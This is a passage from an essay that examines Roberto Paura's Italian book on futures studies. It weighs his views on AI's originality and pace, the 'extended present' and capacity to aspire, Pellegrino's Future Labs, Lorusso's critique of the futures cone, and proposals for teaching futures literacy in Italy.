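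Paura takes a stronger claim from the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, who writes that machine learning "never invents codes and worlds" but reproduces statistical patterns in past data. It therefore cannot recognise or produce anything new and unexpected. Paura concludes that AI has no real predictive ability, at a time when spotting faint early signs of change can be a matter of life and death.

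That conclusion would not follow even if Pasquinelli were right. A system that only reproduces past patterns can still forecast well while those patterns last, as many do in electricity demand or the weather. Paura could more safely conclude that such a system would miss sudden breaks with the past.

Pasquinelli's own claim is too broad, because it covers machine learning in general. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In the second game it made a move so unusual that some professional players at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had started by learning from human games but then improved by playing against itself, so it could go beyond what people had already done.

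A defender of Pasquinelli could stress the words "codes and worlds", since AlphaGo found a new move in Go but didn't invent a new game. It also didn't produce texts or images, which are Paura's main concern.

Go also has a clear test of success, since a player either wins or loses. Developers have trained language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Originality in an essay or a picture is harder to define, so a chatbot's dull prose is weak evidence of a limit on machine learning as a whole.

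Paura also writes that we built AI to produce texts and images because we couldn't think of anything better, and he expects quantum computers to end up planning delivery routes. But scientists had already found other uses for AI, such as predicting the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold, another DeepMind system. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

The charge that AI is extractive does not depend on whether a model can produce anything original. A company may owe money to the writers whose books it used in either case.

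### Was Paura too sceptical about the pace of AI?

Paura's remark that superintelligence is "not around the corner" is hard to test because it has no date attached. In April 2023 it could have meant two years away or twenty. It is also compatible with Ord's estimate of the danger from AI, which covers a century.

The June 2025 essay gives examples of limits that machines have since overcome, which suggest that Paura should be careful about treating AI's present faults as permanent. He recalls a 1999 book on the computers of *Star Trek* that explained how hard it would be to build a machine people could talk to naturally, something he notes we now practically take for granted. He also says that until recently you could trick a chatbot into believing that a kilo of iron weighs more than a kilo of hay.

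A techno-realist can accept that AI is improving quickly without becoming more willing to trust AI companies with the future, because people who build capable machines may still want to use them for the wrong things.

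## What does it mean to occupy the future, and how did Italian readers respond?

Paura distrusts the companies that want to shape the future and wants citizens to shape it instead. Codice presents his book as an invitation to "occupy the future" so that humanity's hopes and utopias can become real, but does not explain the title. Italians use the verb *occupare* when students take over a school in protest, and in 2011 the Occupy Wall Street movement contrasted the richest 1 per cent with everyone else. Paura may have had that kind of occupation in mind, since he complained in 2019 about a future imposed by a 1 per cent.

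### The argument in five steps

Paura's civic argument has five steps, and Codice's description supports some of them better than others. The less well supported steps come from his interviews, editorials and essays. One essay, *Sperare o aspirare?* ("To hope or to aspire?"), compares futures studies with Christian theology. It appears in *The Future as a Problem*, a journal issue edited by Habdankaitė and Sisto (2020).

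| Step | Codice's description of the book | Paura's other texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The future is open. | Yes: the future is not a destiny waiting to come true | Essays of 2020 and 2025 |
| 2. People have become less able to imagine a future unlike the present. | By implication: readers must "recover" the ability to aspire | *Futuri* editorial |
| 3. Powerful groups fill the gap with their own vision. | No | Essays of 2019 and 2020, 2023 interview |
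| 4. Foresight can give this ability back to citizens. | In part: the tools should serve new ways of thinking, but Codice does not mention citizens | 2023 interview |
| 5. Citizens should therefore take up the tools. | Yes, as an invitation to "us" | 2023 interview |

The third step makes the argument political by assigning blame. Without it, people might simply have lost the habit of imagining alternatives. In the 2020 essay, Paura supports this step with a passage from the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann, who wrote that only those who "possess and dominate the present" have an interest in the present ruling the future. People who own nothing want a different future. The passage identifies who gains when the future resembles the present, but it does not show that they caused the resemblance.

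The same essay connects the first step to free will. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, whom Eleonora Barbieri Masini considered a forerunner of futures studies, tried to reconcile human freedom with an all-knowing God. Molina's God knows what each person would freely do in any circumstances, and then chooses the circumstances. Paura imagines a walker who finds a fallen tree across the path. God knows that the walker will turn back rather than climb over it and end up in a ravine. The walker could have climbed over, but Paura doubts that the choice was really free. His doubt also applies to the third step, because a company that can arrange the circumstances in which people choose doesn't need to forbid any future.

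### The extended present

Paura believes that we live in an extended present, in which people can imagine the future only as more of today. In his *Futuri* editorial, he explains how futurists came to share this limited view. In the 1960s and 1970s, they mostly studied the long-term future of the whole world, encouraged by the approach of the year 2000. From about the 1980s, grand political narratives lost influence, hopes of social emancipation failed or turned into dystopias, and futurists began to adopt the methods of business management. Their horizon shrank from the 128 years of *The Limits to Growth* to about ten years, which is usually as far ahead as a company answerable to its shareholders can look.

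A company that wants to avoid large surprises projects the present over the next ten years and plans for the result. Paura calls this "using" (*usare*) the future. He wants futurists to "dare" (*osare*) it by proposing alternatives. He still welcomes professional methods as a way to replace gurus and their prophecies and to open up a field that can seem elitist.

He bases his claim of a shrinking horizon on that one study and a general observation about today's work. The UN's climate panel still uses scenarios that run to 2100, and the longtermists he criticises think much further ahead. His account is most convincing for foresight done for businesses, where he can also explain the change.

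People can look far ahead without imagining a different society. The standard run of *The Limits to Growth* extended to 2100 but kept the world's economic and social rules unchanged. Revolutionaries who plan to overthrow the government next spring imagine a much more radical future, even though they look much less far ahead.

The sociologist Pellegrino (2013), in *Coltivare la capacità di rappresentare il futuro*, describes a similar loss but gives a different cause. For centuries, she writes, churches taught people to understand daily life in relation to heaven. Schools and other modern institutions later taught them to expect progress. As people stopped treating institutions as stores of knowledge, they had to work out the future for themselves, choosing among many competing voices. She traces this change to the modern promise that individuals would decide their own lives.

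If Pellegrino is right, no powerful group had to crowd out the alternatives, which weakens Paura's third step. "Recover" also becomes an awkward word, because churches and schools had handed down a single, settled future. People lost that shared picture rather than practice in comparing several.

### The capacity to aspire

The ability Codice wants readers to recover has a history in anthropology. Arjun Appadurai, who studied organisations of slum-dwellers in Mumbai, uses "capacity to aspire" to mean the ability to imagine a better life and see ways to reach it. Suppose two sixteen-year-olds want to become doctors. One has an aunt who is a doctor, so she knows which exams matter, what the training costs and what to do if she fails the first time. The other wants it just as much but has never met anyone who has done it, and doesn't know what steps to take.

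Appadurai argues that this capacity is unequal across social classes. Pietrabissa and Poli (2025) stress in *Promuovere l'alfabetizzazione ai futuri* that he regards this inequality as a fundamental feature of extreme poverty. It tends to sustain itself, since people get better at finding routes by trying them, and richer people have the means to try more often.

In the 2020 essay, Paura uses Appadurai's ideas to explain what should replace prediction. The great utopias of the twentieth century failed, but groups can still imagine a better future and work towards it, which Appadurai calls a politics of hope. Paura also adopts Appadurai's contrast between an ethics of possibility, which tries to satisfy the legitimate aspirations of groups with little power, and an ethics of probability, which relies on counting and accounting. Appadurai associates the ethics of probability with a capitalism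 that bets on disasters.

The contrast is too sharp if it implies that counting is bad in itself. A neighbourhood that can show how many families share each tap has a stronger case for more taps. Planners also need probabilities, for example when a town's reservoir is ageing.

A larger difficulty is that Appadurai describes an inequality, in which some people have plenty of the capacity and others have little, while Codice's manifesto is written as if everyone had lost it. A course open to all is a reasonable response to a general loss. But if the capacity is unequal, the people who sign up will probably be those who already have most of it, and the course could widen the gap.

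### What happened in the Future Labs

Almost a decade before Paura's book, Pellegrino studied something close to his fourth step. She led five Future Labs with about 500 participants in Emilia-Romagna, a northern region where people have traditionally trusted local institutions more than in the rest of Italy. Most of the labs were part of a regional project to involve citizens in planning local social services.

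Robert Jungk, a writer and campaigner against nuclear weapons, proposed the method in the 1970s because he thought political debate had become better at criticising the present than at exploring alternatives. It has three phases:

1. **Criticism.** Participants describe or act out the troubles of daily life, then ask what would happen if nothing changed. In Parma, young rappers competed to perform on the words "present" and "future".
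2. **Vision.** Some participants each propose a desirable future. In a room of about 100 people, 10 to 15 usually did so. The others choose which proposal to join, and each group discusses who would gain, who would be left out and who would resist.
3. **Project.** The groups identify the first practical steps.

In the first phase, people complained most about feeling powerless. They could not agree on where power lay, and alternated between complaining that too many people were involved in every decision and that a few still decided everything. Students talked more about exhaustion and the speed of their days. When participants described the probable future, they often described the present continuing, as we would expect from Paura's idea of an extended present.

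Yet every lab produced many visions in the second phase. Pellegrino counts 39 discussion groups in her abstract and about 38 in her account of the methods. These were the most popular themes:

| Vision | Groups | What participants suggested |
|---|---|---|
| A slower future | 8 | Sharing goods and services, such as one parent collecting six children, or buses replacing cars |
| A future with less money | 6 | Recognising work in ways other than wages, for example by exchanging time |
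| A future of common goods | 5 | Schools and clinics where people also have time to talk and eat cake |
| A playful future | 4 | Generations spending their days together, and adults working more in groups |
| A less bureaucratic world | 3 | People telling one another what they expect instead of relying on paperwork |

These results suggest that people who struggle to imagine a different future can describe alternatives when they have time, a group to work with and a structure. They do not show that the labs gave people this ability, because Pellegrino neither compared the participants with similar people who did not attend nor measured what they could imagine beforehand. The participants were mostly well-educated people aged 25 to 55, and many had chosen to come, although three labs included students and social workers who attended as compulsory training. Pellegrino also led the labs herself.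 The third phase was still under way when she wrote, so she could not report whether any vision had changed a local service.

Pellegrino concludes that people still have a sense of the future but need new places and methods to bring it out. This is encouraging for Paura's fourth step but a reason to tone down the second, since people may have lost only the occasions for using that sense.

### Can foresight serve anyone but the people who pay for it?

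Paura's warning about "using" the future raises a problem for his own proposal, because citizens would be taking up tools that companies have spent decades adapting to their own needs. In *Late Futurism*, the design writer Lorusso (2025) puts the problem more harshly when he discusses designers and consultants who advertise their "radical imagination" on LinkedIn. He argues that the phrase once belonged to social movements and that its move to the conference room is "a textbook case of elite capture". He asks whether a company's foresight officer could imagine a scenario in which the company fails, and perhaps even argue that this would be preferable.

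Companies can manage the first part. Banks, for example, regularly test whether they would survive a crash. The second part is much harder, because few employees can recommend that their employer cease to exist, even if its customers or neighbours would be better off.

Lorusso's essay also contains the best reply, in its praise for *The World after Amazon*, a collection of speculative stories by Amazon workers. Its editors organised meetings and writing workshops and mostly left the imagining to the workers, who did not need Amazon to survive in its present form. Who sets the question seems to matter more than which method they use.

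The labs in Emilia-Romagna give mixed evidence on this. The regional government backed most of them, but participants spoke of "the death of institutions" and complained that public services treated them as numbers. Yet many of the futures they liked best were improved versions of those services, which would have suited the region. Pellegrino thinks the region's long investment in public services influenced what people imagined.

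### What if citizens want different futures?

A slower economy might please an overworked manager but worry a waiter who depends on extra shifts. The Future Labs mostly avoided such conflicts because people joined the vision they already liked. Their discussions of winners and losers were useful, but the people who stood to lose were often in another room or had not attended.

Paura accepts that groups will choose different futures, so the best reply on his behalf is that foresight does not have to make them agree. Councils and elections already settle disputes, and scenarios can show voters the drawbacks of each option and who would bear them. Pietrabissa and Poli do not promise agreement either. They hold that people's aspirations cannot all be ranked on a single scale, and write that learning to think about the future may "perhaps" lead to shared choices.

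This reply leaves the final decision to ordinary politics, where money and influence still count. It also allows that citizens may consider several radical futures and reject them all. One of Pellegrino's participants said she did not see a future beyond schools and family clinics, and wanted people to reclaim them and spend time there. If most citizens felt the same, foresight would have succeeded, but Paura's call for a radically different future would not have persuaded them.

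### Lorusso's objection to the futures cone

Lorusso's deeper objection is to how futures studies represents time. Many futurists use a diagram called the futures cone, which Joseph Voros published in 2003. It shows the present as a point from which possibilities spread out over time. Probable futures lie near the centre, less likely ones further out, and "preposterous" ones at the edge. Users then mark the area they consider preferable.

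According to Lorusso, this makes history look like a carpet unrolling from a single point. The futures in the cone differ, but all follow from the present. He thinks radical change is more like cat's cradle, the game in which players pull a loop of string between their fingers. Each player makes small moves without knowing the result, and suddenly the string looks like a star or an animal. No one can explain how the figure came about until afterwards.

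Lorusso calls the cone deterministic, which is the wrong word for a diagram with many possible endings. His stronger, underlying point is that people fill the cone with futures they can already think of, so it tends to leave out whatever would surprise them most. This happened to science fiction writers whose stories are full of aliens and flying cars but, as he notes, still seem unmistakably 1950s.

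Paura largely agrees. In the essay for Habdankaitė and Sisto, he uses Moltmann's distinction between two Latin words for the future, *futurum*, which develops out of the present, and *adventus*, which is something new that arrives. Moltmann complained that extrapolation merely prolongs the present. Paura thinks futures studies has since moved towards Moltmann's position by giving up prediction for anticipation.

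Paura and Lorusso disagree about what imagination can do next. Lorusso thinks the idea of a better future is dead and that imagination is useful mainly for making the present look strange. But Paura also quotes the sociologist Paolo Jedlowski, who defines utopia as estrangement, the ability to question existing arrangements. Someone who imagines a city without cars may start to wonder why parked cars take up so much of the street, even if they never live in such a city.

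The best reply to Lorusso is that if nobody can recognise something new before it arrives, nobody can plan for it, with or without a cone. People still have to decide this year whether to close a school or repair a reservoir, and to do that they need to compare the futures they can think of. They should remember that the cone shows the limits of their own ideas, not the limits of what can happen.

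### Teaching people to think about the future

If the capacity to aspire grows with practice, schools are an obvious place to develop it. In a paper published by ASviS, an alliance of Italian organisations that promotes sustainable development, Pietrabissa and Poli propose teaching "futures literacy" throughout Italian education. UNESCO launched the idea about fifteen years ago. Some supporters treat futures literacy as an ability everyone already has, while Pietrabissa and Poli compare it to reading and writing, which everyone should learn but few need to master. Students would learn that the future is more than a continuation of the present, how to distinguish possible, probable and preferable futures, and how people use ideas about the future in the present.

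Italian teachers have been running such classes since 2015. In one exercise for the fourth year of primary school, children consider whether people will live together or alone, and with or without rules. The two questions produce four scenarios, which the children draw or write about before deciding which best fits their class and their community. In another version, students think about their own lives by learning how earlier generations coped with change, imagining several futures for themselves, and then returning to the choices they face today. This order is meant to dispel the impression that the future will be like the past.

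For universities, Pietrabissa and Poli suggest a two-hour introductory seminar or an optional course of eight to ten hours, plus modules for doctoral students and online courses open to the public. They acknowledge that futures literacy is at an early stage and that someone still has to train the teachers and work out the costs. Pupils take tests at the beginning and end of the school workshops, but the paper gives no results.

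Compulsory schooling is the most promising part of the plan, because it reaches children whose families would never sign up for a workshop. The university proposals aim instead to form a ruling class that can think long term. In autumn 2025 a course in Catania, with Paura's institute among its partners, offered 120 hours of training to 50 high-achieving students and young leaders. If Italy expands such courses before bringing this training to schools, it will give more practice to people who already have plenty.

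The paper also thanks several corporate partners, including the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for supporting the wider initiative, although its authors take sole responsibility for the text. Companies can fund good education, but Paura's warning is a reason to ask who chooses the questions students discuss.

### How Italian readers responded

There is little public evidence of how readers responded to the book. A limited online search found no signed review in an Italian newspaper, magazine or journal, though some may exist in print or behind paywalls. SISSA announced a conversation at a festival in Trieste between Paura and the biologist Danilo Zagaria about why present generations are largely unable to think about tomorrow. This subject is close to the book's, but the notice does not mention the book. Pietrabissa and Poli thank Paura for his comments and share his interest in aspiration and utopia,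 but their bibliography lists none of his works.
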